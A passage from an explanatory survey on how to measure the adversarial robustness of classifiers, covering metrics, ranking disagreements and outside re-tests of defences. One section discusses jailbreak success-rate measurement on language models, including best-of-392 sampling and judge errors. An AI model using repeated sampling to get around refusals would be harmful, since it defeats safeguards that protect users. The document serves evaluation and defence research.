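With q = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. A website that bans an account after one rejected upload gives an attacker far fewer attempts than a company whose product attackers can test at home. An attacker who can follow gradients doesn't need to guess at random, so q is largely irrelevant for that attacker.

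Probabilistic robustness uses this share directly, counting an image as robust if no more than a small share ρ of random permitted changes causes an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some problems, training for probabilistic robustness needs no more data than ordinary learning and barely lowers clean accuracy, even when ρ is tiny. Worst-case robustness can require far more data and lower clean accuracy far more. The probabilistic metric now has its own benchmark, *PRBench* (2025).

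Probabilistic robustness is a better metric for random disturbances such as sensor noise than for deliberate attacks. Olivier and Raj cite earlier findings that it is largely uncorrelated with adversarial robustness. Random sampling also misses very rare failures that a deliberate search for the worst case may find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

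Olivier and Raj's own metric, adversarial sparsity, keeps the attacker but restricts the search. Under ℓ∞, it works as follows:

1. Move every pixel value up or down by the full budget, choosing each direction at random.
2. Put the pixel values in a random order and let PGD reset only the first m of them.
3. Find the smallest m at which PGD causes an error.
4. Repeat from about 100 random starts and take the average.

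A higher average means harmful changes are harder to come across. The metric applies only to images that have at least one adversarial example within the budget.

The average is not a simple count of harmful changes. If the changes were scattered evenly, sparsity would fall roughly with the logarithm of their number, so removing 99% of them would raise it by only log₂(100), or about 6.6 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values.

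The clustering of harmful changes matters much more. Suppose one network makes an error whenever a particular pixel value goes up, so half of all full-budget changes are harmful. Half of the random starts need no resets and the others need about 1,536 on average, which gives a sparsity of about 768. If only 1% of another network's changes were harmful but they were evenly scattered, its sparsity would be about 6. The first network would look far more robust despite having fifty times as many harmful changes. Olivier and Raj acknowledge this kind of distortion and assume that harmful changes are similarly distributed in the networks they compare.

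With that assumption, they found that many gains on robustness leaderboards came from removing the few remaining harmful changes around images that were already almost robust. They also found that most defences broken by strong attacks had not reduced the number of harmful changes at all, so their score of zero was fair. This limits the metric's practical value, because it was invented mainly for partly effective defences.

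### The weakest inputs

An average over images can also hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. This matters most when the attacker can choose which input to start from, because they need only one that works, like a thief with a hundred stolen cards.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, try to expose such weaknesses by planting mislabelled examples, or canaries, in the training data. Their audit has four steps:

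1. Train a reference network and use it to find training images that a small change would probably push into another class.
2. Relabel 1% of the training images, choosing the most vulnerable ones and giving each its most likely wrong label.
3. Train the defended network on the altered data and keep only the canaries whose false label it has learned.
4. Run 20 steps of PGD on each of these, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, to see whether the network returns to the original label.

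The table shows the results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. MART is a variant that concentrates on misclassified and difficult images.

| Training method | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries returned to their original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
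| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three networks score similarly on the usual metrics but differ by up to 27 points on the canaries. The method of Mądry and colleagues returned 61.13% of the learned canaries to their original labels with a budget of only 4/255. Jung and Szyller take the gap between the last column and the ordinary success rate as evidence that standard tests miss systematic failures.

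That reading is too strong. A canary's original label is its true label, so a successful "attack" here corrects an error the auditors planted. The network has also seen thousands of correctly labelled images that pull it towards the true label. Unsurprisingly, a false label on a borderline image is easier to overturn than a correct answer on an ordinary one. The comparison between methods is also uncertain because the rates cover different images. TRADES learned nearly all of its canaries, while the method of Mądry and colleagues learned only two thirds.

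The results for certified defences are easier to interpret. With randomised smoothing, no attack succeeded within a guaranteed radius. The average guaranteed ℓ2 radius was 0.449 on ordinary images but 0.061 on the unusual images used as canaries, so the average for ordinary images was a poor guide to the protection of unusual ones.

A simpler check, which needs no false labels, is to report the 5th percentile of the minimum perturbation across correctly classified inputs, alongside the average. Attacks still give only upper bounds on these distances, but the figure describes the real classifier on real inputs.

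### A metric for a malware filter

Malware authors want the filter to label a harmful program as harmless. As Carlini and colleagues note, a defender testing for evasion may not care about the opposite error. The altered program must still carry out the attack, but it need not be close to the original in ℓp distance. AURORA's discount for implausible records only partly accounts for these conditions, since a plausible record may no longer carry out the attack.

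What limits these attackers is mainly cost. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a filter that attackers can fool may still be useful if it relies on features that are expensive to change. A suitable headline metric is therefore the evasion rate at a given cost:

E(b) = (malicious programs that an attacker can get past the filter for b or less) / (all malicious programs tested)

E(0) is the ordinary miss rate, because it counts the programs that the filter misses without any alteration. The tester also has to hold the false alarm rate fixed, because a filter that blocked everything would have an evasion rate of zero.

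Suppose two filters each block 1% of harmless programs and catch all unaltered malware. An attacker can disguise 70 of 100 malicious programs well enough to pass the first filter, at $50 each, and finds no way to disguise the rest. The attacker can get all 100 past the second filter, but only by rewriting each one for $2,000.

| Most the attacker will spend per program | Evasion rate, first filter | Evasion rate, second filter |
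|---|---|---|
| $500 | 70% | 0% |
| No limit | 70% | 100% |

An ordinary attack success rate ignores cost, so it would rank the first filter higher. If a successful infection is worth $500 to the attacker, the second is much safer. The same reasoning covers repeated attempts. If each disguised version costs $5 and has a 2% chance of getting through, a success costs $250 on average, so the attack is still profitable.

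An attacker who can use any program that does the job will pick the one that is cheapest to disguise, so the lowest cost matters more than the share. Costs are also hard to estimate and can fall quickly once someone automates the work. A tester should therefore report E(b) for several values of b, with the date and the tools used.

### A metric for a road-sign reader

Researchers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Both methods take less effort, require no knowledge of machine learning, and work against any system that reads signs, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Carlini and colleagues add that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

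If tampering is rare, errors on ordinary signs dominate the risk. A reasonable headline metric is the expected harm per sign:

H = (1 − p) × m₀ + p × w × m₁

Here p is the share of signs that someone has tampered with, m₀ is the miss rate on other signs, including dirty, tilted and rain-covered ones, and m₁ is the miss rate on tampered signs. The weight w measures how much more harm a miss does on a tampered sign than on an ordinary one.

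Suppose one classifier misses 0.1% of ordinary stop signs and 80% of tampered ones, while another misses 0.4% and 30%. The second has much higher adversarial accuracy, 70% compared with 20%. But if one sign in 10,000 has been tampered with and a miss is equally harmful on either kind of sign (w = 1), the first misses about 11 signs in 10,000 and the second about 40. The second is the better choice only if people tamper with more than about one sign in 170. If a miss on a tampered sign is ten times as harmful, that threshold falls to about one in 1,700.

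Gilmer and colleagues give a similar calculation for three real networks. One defence, adversarial logit pairing, was a better choice than an undefended network only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The attack in that test took only ten steps, so a stronger attack could raise the threshold. The third network was not the best choice at any attack frequency, although it beat the undefended network under attack and the defended one on ordinary images.

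Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, cautions against treating all errors alike. Attackers can exploit an error repeatedly if it is easy to find and occurs in many models, even if the inputs that cause it are extremely rare in ordinary use. For example, a single altered sign could fool every passing car, so the value of p should reflect how many times cars encounter it.

Worst-case tests are still useful here, because a search over realistic angles, lighting and dirt can expose rare failures before they happen on the road. The headline figure should also measure how the whole car performs, because a map that records the junction can prevent an accident even when the sign reader fails.

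### Whether tailored metrics prevent comparison

An obvious objection is that if every developer derives a metric from a different attacker, nobody can compare the results. Developers could also choose the attacker against whom their product does best. A standard ℓp test avoids both problems. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a claim that anyone can try to refute: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full access and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

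Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp limits don't match real threats, but they argue that the standard test is still a useful minimum requirement, because a classifier without ℓp robustness will almost certainly lack robustness to more realistic attacks too. This is plausible for photographs that an attacker can upload directly, but much less convincing for malware or network traffic, where a small numerical change may produce a file that doesn't run or a connection that can't exist.

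Passing the hurdle also shows little about other attacks, since the MNIST network failed on altered backgrounds. Gilmer and colleagues report that early researchers treated ℓp limits as a toy problem that was easy to measure, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. They judged that, by 2018, the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

Comparing classifiers requires a shared test, but it need not be an ℓp test. Testers could evaluate all malware filters on the same programs, with the same false alarm rate and price list, and all sign readers on the same signs, with the same assumed rate of tampering. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, builds on Gilmer and colleagues' approach with a formal security game, which would help testers state such rules precisely. Buyers could then compare products for the same use, which is the comparison they need.

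The standard ℓp score remains more practical for researchers who compare general training methods, because they have no single use in mind. Gilmer and colleagues suggest adding a test with families of harmless changes, such as rotations or altered backgrounds, and keeping at least one family out of training. This would show whether a defence works on changes it was not designed for. They warn that these random changes are weaker than a determined attack, so a good result would not prove that a classifier is secure.

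## Whether different metrics rank classifiers the same way

A buyer's choice of metric matters only if reasonable metrics rank classifiers differently. Models A and B are examples constructed to show that metrics can disagree. Experiments on real networks show how often they do and why.

Most of these experiments compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

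Here n is the number of classifiers and d is the difference between a classifier's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. With five classifiers, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ to 0.9. With 20, the best classifier could fall to 12th place while the others kept their order, and ρ would still be 0.90. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that two metrics rank the same classifier first.

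### Thirty defences, four distances and ten budgets

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset. They ranked the defences under AutoAttack at each of ten perturbation budgets. Between budgets, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten moved by at least two under ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Within each comparison, the attack, the distance and the images stayed the same, so the changes in rank came from the budget.

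These counts compare each defence's best rank with its worst, so a single very small or very large budget can produce a big change in rank. Moderate changes in budget affect the rankings less. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) ranked 17 CIFAR-10 networks by AutoAttack accuracy at ℓ2 budgets of 0.3 and 0.7, on either side of the usual 0.5. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, which would mean that a network typically moved one or two places.

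Scionis and colleagues then ranked the defences by average distance, using the Defense Optimality Index, which doesn't require choosing a budget. They estimated the distances with combinations of minimum-norm attacks, drawn from seven algorithms and limited to 12,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) per image.

The published figures also give accuracy at the standard budget under the same attacks, so we can compare it directly with average distance. On CIFAR-10, the two metrics' rankings have a correlation of 0.99 under ℓ∞ and 0.80 under ℓ2. Even under ℓ∞, the defence with the largest average distance ranks only third by accuracy at 8/255.

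Under ℓ2, the two defences whose ranks change most were trained in unusual ways. One, trained against ℓ1 changes, ranks 14th by accuracy at the standard budget and third by average distance. The other, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together, rises from 15th to seventh. At a budget of 0.5, it classifies 58.9% of images correctly, while one of the ℓ∞-trained defences classifies 70.3% correctly. But its accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows and eventually becomes the higher of the two, so it scores slightly higher on the index, at 60.4% to 59.5%.

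Changing the distance has a much larger effect. The table gives the ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences on the index.

| Changes used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (the ℓ∞ leader) | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| ℓ2, on a ResNet-18 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
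| ℓ∞, on a ResNet-18 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |

The defence ranked first under ℓ∞ is in the bottom half under each of the other distances. Across all 20 defences, the correlation between rankings is 0.93 for ℓ1 and ℓ2, but only 0.05 for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Three weak defences that come last under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ raise even that second correlation. Among the other 17, it is −0.55, so defences that did well under one of these two distances tended to do badly under the other.

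Adversarial training explains much of this, because it makes a network more resistant to the kind of change used in training. The two ResNet-18 networks in the table are the closest to a controlled comparison, since they share a design and come from the same earlier paper. The ℓ2-trained network leads under ℓ2 but ranks three places below the ℓ∞-trained one under ℓ∞.

The ten ImageNet defences were all trained against ℓ∞ changes, and their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rankings have a correlation of 0.90. The shared training distance doesn't fully explain this agreement, because the correlation is only 0.46 among the 12 CIFAR-10 defences trained against ℓ∞ changes. How closely rankings under two distances agree therefore depends heavily on which classifiers a study includes.

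These reversals are unlikely to be due to too few queries. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and distance, the classifiers ranked in the same order at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and in the other two the order barely changed.

### Metrics that give every classifier the same score

A metric can't rank classifiers if nearly all of them get the same score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, which compared 18 standard ImageNet networks on attack success rate, distortion, CLEVER scores and transferability (how often adversarial examples built on one network fool another).

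The success rate of the strongest attacks was close to 100% on every network, so it couldn't separate them. Distortion and CLEVER could, and both suggested that more accurate networks were easier to fool. Su and colleagues fitted a line to the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness:

ℓ∞ distortion ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate)

On this line, halving the error rate lowers the distortion by about 0.02. The study puts this at roughly 60% of the distortion for AlexNet, the least accurate of the six networks. It plots each metric against accuracy but doesn't report rank correlations, so it shows that distortion and CLEVER share a trend, but not that they rank all 18 networks in the same order.

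The success rate did vary when Su and colleagues made the attack's task harder, but it became a misleading measure of robustness. They required the Carlini–Wagner attack to give the wrong class a lead of 40 in the network's raw scores. The success rate on one small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, fell almost to zero, although the distortion results showed that this network was among the easiest to fool. Networks produce scores on different scales, so a lead of 40 is much harder to reach on some than on others.

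Transferability gave no single ranking, because each result depends on two networks. Across the 306 ordered pairs, adversarial examples built on the two VGG networks fooled networks from other families most often, while those built on most other networks worked mainly within their own family. Direction could also matter within a pair, since examples from VGG 16 often fooled Inception-v2 but the reverse was rare.

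Guo and colleagues later found the opposite problem, with a distortion metric that was nearly the same for networks of very different accuracy. They tested one undefended CIFAR-10 network and four adversarially trained ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0% to 50.3%, but the average normalised distortion under FGSM was 6.5% or 6.6% for all five.

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, so the researcher sets the size of the perturbation. The average size can still differ slightly between classifiers because the attack succeeds on different images or because some pixel values reach the end of their range. A minimum-norm attack would have let the perturbations differ in size.

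On ImageNet, accuracy did not separate the networks, and Guo and colleagues' two boundary distances gave conflicting results. EBD measures how far one can move in random directions before the label changes. EBD-2 counts the small steps an iterative attack needs to change it.

| ImageNet network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | EBD | EBD-2 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 35.2 | 2.2 |
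| PGD adversarial training | 0.2% | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| TRADES | 0.1% | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 0.0% | 45.2 | 3.0 |

EBD ranks the undefended network above two of the three adversarially trained networks in the table and above a fourth that scored 20.0, but EBD-2 ranks it last. Each attack step moves a pixel value by 0.0005, so on average the attack needed a change of only about 0.001 to fool the undefended network.

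The choice of directions probably explains the conflict. Random paths to the boundary are even less direct on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because a standard 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 150,528 values. If the boundary were flat, the shortest of 1,000 such paths would be more than 100 times as long as the minimum perturbation. At that distance, EBD measures the network's robustness to heavy noise. A network can be robust to noise and still have an adversarial example very close to the original image. EBD did rank the undefended network last on CIFAR-10, so the conflict doesn't arise on every dataset.

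### Rankings that mostly agree

Different attacks can rank networks in almost the same order when researchers run each attack on every network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack for networks from RobustBench's ImageNet list, on the same 1,000 images. For 11 of these networks, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, but the two rankings have a correlation of 0.99.

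AutoAttack changed the ranking of defences far more in 2020, when Croce and Hein compared its results with published figures, but each of those figures came from a different attack. The 2026 comparison also leaves out two MeanSparse networks because they build on other networks in the study. MeanSparse is one of the components known to make AutoAttack overstate robustness, so the near-perfect agreement may not extend to defences that use such components.

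In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet networks by their accuracy under FGSM and PGD relative to clean accuracy. They report that AutoAttack, a stronger attack, led to very similar conclusions. Those conclusions were mainly about training methods and network designs, so the similarity doesn't show that individual networks kept their ranks.

Accuracy and distance can also agree fairly well. Li and colleagues measured AutoAttack accuracy and average Carlini–Wagner distortion for 17 CIFAR-10 networks on the same 500 computer-generated images, and their figures give a correlation of 0.85 between the two metrics. The correlation between AutoAttack accuracy on the generated images and on the official test set was only 0.73, so changing the images affected the ranking more than changing the metric did. The generated images were also easier to classify under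 attack, so random sampling explains only part of the difference.

Li and colleagues collected these results to test their attack-free metric, GREAT Score. It takes the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, averages it across generated images, and multiplies by √(π/2), or about 1.25. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with RobustBench's. This rose to 0.90 after they adjusted the networks' outputs to maximise agreement with Carlini–Wagner distortion, so the higher figure depends on an attack. *GF-Score* (2026) made a similar adjustment using only clean accuracy and matched the ImageNet ranking perfectly, but the original study had only five ImageNet networks.

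Metrics may also agree only within families. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026), CLEVER ranked CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as a measure of how sharply a network's output probabilities respond to its input. Results from the Carlini–Wagner attack gave a different order, which matched another measure from the same paper. Two metrics built on similar quantities can give the same ranking even when it does not reflect which network is harder to fool.

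### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two rankings can differ because of chance, a weak attack, different denominators or differences in what the metrics measure. *PRBench* shows all four causes in the table's seven ResNet-18 networks, which were trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods. CLP and ALP are two forms of logit pairing, KL-PGD is a variant of PGD training, and AT-PR aims for robustness to random changes. The "answers kept" column is accuracy under AutoAttack divided by clean accuracy, which equals 100% minus the attack success rate.

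| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ten-step PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Correct answers kept under AutoAttack | Correct answers kept under random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.47% | 54.12% | 49.05% | 60.2% | 99.53% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 54.09% | 48.99% | 58.8% | 99.55% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 54.41% | 48.41% | 65.4% | 99.27% |
| MART | 82.26% | 54.83% | 46.94% | 57.1% | 99.56% |
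| PGD | 83.83% | 50.86% | 46.34% | 55.3% | 99.63% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 49.40% | 44.77% | 51.1% | 99.63% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 48.22% | 44.01% | 51.0% | 99.68% |

Differences in ranking can be due to chance, which should be ruled out first. CLP leads TRADES by 0.06 percentage points under AutoAttack, which is six images in a test set of N = 10,000. If CLP alone classifies b images correctly under attack and TRADES alone classifies c correctly, the gap is (b − c)/N and its standard error is about √(b + c)/N. If b + c were 600, the standard error would be about 0.24 points, four times the gap.

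Testing both networks on the same images reduces this error because networks tend to fail on the same ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compared which images survived AutoAttack on 16 successfully trained networks and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.82 between pairs. A researcher can check a ranking without running new attacks by drawing new samples from the tested images thousands of times and counting how often two classifiers swap places.

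Resampling test images doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained the same kinds of network repeatedly from different random starting points. The standard deviation of certified robustness was larger than many of the improvements reported in the literature. On MNIST, networks that did unusually well on one set of test images tended to do well on another, but this tendency was weak on a task of detecting frost on Mars. Comparing training methods therefore requires several networks per method, while a buyer choosing between two finished networks only has to account for the choice of test images.

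MART ranks first under ten steps of PGD but fourth under AutoAttack, on the same network and with the same metric. Its rank changes because the PGD attack is weak. MART's score is 7.9 points lower under AutoAttack, while CLP's is 5.1 points lower. To settle which of two defences is more robust, researchers should test both networks with more steps, more restarts and attacks designed for each defence until neither score falls further.

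Even then, a better attack might exist, so the ranking of two classifiers is certain only if the lower bound on one's robust accuracy is above the upper bound on the other's. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both numbers needed for this comparison, certified accuracy (the lower bound) and accuracy under attack (the upper bound), at several perturbation budgets.

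ALP ranks third by accuracy under AutoAttack but first by the share of its correct answers that it keeps under attack. The second metric divides by the number of images classified correctly before the attack, which is far lower for ALP. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that the area under a robustness curve likewise can't fairly compare networks with different clean accuracy. Recomputing both metrics from the same image-by-image results, with the same denominator, shows whether the denominator alone explains ALP's change in rank.

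Another check is to compare networks only on images that they all classify correctly. Su and colleagues did this with the 327 images that all 18 of their networks got right, and the trends from their main comparison held. Such a subset leaves out images that the weaker networks misclassified, so it can't replace results on the full test set.

The last column instead shows how often a correct answer survives a random change of up to 0.03 per pixel value. AT-PR is first on this measure and last under AutoAttack. PRBench calculates the random-change figures only over images that the network initially gets right. Multiplying them by clean accuracy puts both metrics on all test images, and the two rankings still have a correlation of −0.79, so the different denominators don't fully explain the disagreement. A stronger attack wouldn't remove it either, because no attacker chooses the random changes.

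Metrics can also measure different aspects of robustness to the same kind of attack. *GF-Score* reports that rankings shift substantially when the score penalises networks for protecting some classes much better than others. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 networks, which matters more to users who need to recognise cats than to those who care about average robustness.

When two metrics measure different things, an operator can't decide which ranking to use by measuring more precisely. The operator could instead run separate tests of the classifiers, using the attacks and accidents expected in service. The better metric for that operator is the one whose ranking better predicts the resulting harm, though the other metric could be better for another operator running the same classifiers.

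## Criteria for picking a few metrics, and who can judge independently

An operator who knows which errors matter must still choose among dozens of published metrics. Researchers who recommend a short list justify it by some combination of six criteria: wide use, clear meaning, comparability between classifiers with different clean accuracy, little overlap between metrics, little computation, and no need for true labels or access to the model's internals.

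### Applying the criteria to the four common metrics

All four metrics are widely used, so popularity doesn't narrow the choice. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists attack success rate and the ℓp size of the perturbation among the usual measures in papers on attacks. HEART, a toolkit for testing image classifiers and object detectors, uses accuracy before and after an attack. MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*, a software module for scoring attacks and defences, computes the misclassification rate and average distance. Wide use makes a metric's results easier to compare with older ones, but it doesn't show that the metric measures robustness well.

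It is harder to find metrics with a clear meaning. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that the notion of robustness is "ill-defined". One result is that the HEART toolkit computes "robust" accuracy over all inputs but "adversarial" accuracy only over inputs that the classifier initially got right, although most papers treat the two names as synonyms. The earlier classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and then gets 450 of those wrong under attack, so its robust accuracy is 45% and its adversarial accuracy is 50%.

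Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy shows how much an attack hurt the classifier. HEART suggests that adversarial accuracy can be used the same way, but it can't. If clean accuracy is 90% and the attack fails on every image, HEART's adversarial accuracy is 100%, which gives a "loss" of minus 10 points.

*Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) defines attack success rate differently, as successful attacks divided by all test inputs. Like the prediction change rate, this measure makes a classifier look more robust if it was already wrong on some inputs before the attack.

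MindSpore's module averages distortion over only the successful adversarial examples and returns −1 if there are none. Sorting classifiers from highest to lowest average distortion therefore puts a classifier that no attack fooled at the bottom.

Even a well-defined error may not matter. ImageNet has many similar classes, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may be harmless. Its ImageNet tests therefore used targeted attacks with randomly chosen target classes.

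A good metric should also not drift with the number of test images. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) shows that the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds on at least one image in the sample fails this requirement. It approaches zero for every model as the sample grows. An average over images doesn't have this problem.

The three rates take about the same effort to measure, because a single run of an attack gives all of them. Average distortion is informative only with a minimum-norm attack. None of the four metrics requires access to the model's internals, but the strongest attacks do. Silva and colleagues prefer attacks that need only queries, and four of the five in their tool work that way. An operator without access to the internals has to run a weaker test, which gives the model a better score.

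| Criterion | Adversarial accuracy | Misclassification rate | Attack success rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear meaning | Usually | Only if the paper says what it compares the new label with | At least four formulas in use | Only with a stated distance and set of inputs |
| Allows for unequal clean accuracy | No | No | Partly | Depends on the treatment of initial errors |
| Work beyond one fixed-budget attack | None | None | None | A minimum-norm attack |
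| Needs true labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to identify errors |

The prediction change rate is the exception on labels, at the price of not showing whether an answer is right.

### How much the metrics repeat one another

By the identity given earlier, clean accuracy and any one of the three rates determine the other two. Without clean accuracy, a single rate leaves much undetermined. If adversarial accuracy is 45%, the attack success rate could be anywhere from zero (if clean accuracy is 45%) to 55% (if clean accuracy is 100%). If the attack success rate is 50%, adversarial accuracy could be anything up to 50%.

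A report that gives clean accuracy and all four metrics contains five figures but only three independent facts: how often the classifier is right before the attack, how many of those correct answers the attack overturns, and how much it changed the inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe clean accuracy, attack success rate and adversarial accuracy as complementary, but the third can be calculated from the first two. Reporting all three is still useful as a check. If a paper reports 90% clean accuracy, a 50% attack success rate and 55% adversarial accuracy, it contains an error or uses an unusual definition, because the third figure should be 45%.

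The repetition is less exact for classifiers with random components, which may get an image wrong on one run and right on the next. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested such a classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, so they attacked every image, including those it had initially got wrong.

Average distortion adds information but isn't enough on its own. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) averages only over successful attacks, because "distortion makes no sense for a failure", and reports the probability of success alongside the average. When an attack succeeds on every input, as in the experiments of Burkard and Lagesse, the success rate is the same for every classifier, so they have to be compared by distortion.

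A single list can replace all these figures. For each test image, it gives the size of the smallest successful perturbation the attacks found, with zero if the classifier was already wrong and a mark if every attack failed. Readers can use it to calculate any of the rates at any budget the attacks covered, and the average distortion under whichever convention they prefer. For the CIFAR-10 test set, the list has only 10,000 entries.

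### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when a difference in attack success rates supports the claim that one system is safer than another. Its examples are jailbreaks, attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse, but the reasoning also applies to classifiers.

They set two conditions. "Conceptual coherence" means the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial would lack it if researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. "Measurement validity" means each rate accurately estimates its quantity.

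One earlier study violated the coherence condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, but it could choose from 392 responses per request for its own jailbreak and only one for the rival. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent one model 160 plain requests without a jailbreak, repeating each 50 times with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, although a different program judged the responses.

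The judging program can break the validity condition. Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability α, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes but also wrongly flags a share f of failures. The expected success rate is

t × α + f × (1 − α).

A judge that is 80% accurate on two equally vulnerable systems can still create a 14-point gap between their measured attack success rates. Suppose the true rate, α, is 50% for both. If the judge flags 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed ones (f) on the first system, the measured rate is 46%. If t is 90% and f is 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%.

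Tests of image classifiers mostly avoid this problem, because a small perturbation budget keeps the true label fixed and the judge only has to compare the classifier's label with it. Coherence is still a problem. An attack with 20 random restarts has more chances to succeed than an attack with one, so the two success rates measure different things.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between classifiers, because each rate leaves out the images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so the two rates cover different images. Suppose one classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and the attack then fools it on 450 of them, while another gets 700 right and is fooled on 280. The attack success rates are 50% and 40%, which favours the second classifier. But if the second classifier's 700 images are all among the first's 900, the attack may have fooled the first on all 200 of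 the other images and on only 250 of the shared 700, or 36%, which would make the first classifier harder to fool on the images both got right.

### Independent of what?

Someone who wants an objective measure of robustness may want one that doesn't depend on the other classifiers compared, the attack, the threat model, or the tester's interests.

All four common metrics use only a classifier's own results, so adding a competitor doesn't change its score. Scores that rescale results against a pool of classifiers, such as the Defense Optimality Index, depend on which other classifiers are in the pool.

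Evaluators can judge robustness independently of the attack only in part, by computing exact minimum perturbations for small networks and pairs of bounds for some larger ones. For other networks, images on which the attack failed may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

Zhang and colleagues used an existing test to check whether an attack's failure is good evidence of robustness. The tester replaces a classifier's final layer and retrains it so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack one defence's developers had used found an example only 60% of the time, so its failures on the original classifier were poor evidence of robustness.

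Every robustness metric depends on a threat model, which defines the changes an attacker can make. An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, and *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* notes that the success rate reaches 100% for every model once the perturbation size is unlimited. Even a limited threat model can be too broad to allow a useful comparison. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. A narrow threat model can leave out attacks that matter, since an attacker needs only one route that the defence doesn't cover, as *Position* (2025) observes. Someone therefore has to decide which changes to count, and that person can publish the decision and need not be the developer.

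The evaluator's interests are the remaining consideration, because developers who test their own defence benefit from a high score. Re-tests by outsiders show how much this might matter.

### What outside re-tests found

Early on, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tested, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven masked their gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the other two, and its claims held up.

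In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences. This is worrying because the developers had already tried to design attacks against their own defences, so knowing the right method was not enough. Developers have little reason to continue once an attack fails, while outsiders have to keep going to get a publishable result. Developers also have the harder burden of proof, because they have to show that no attack can work and a single working attack refutes them.

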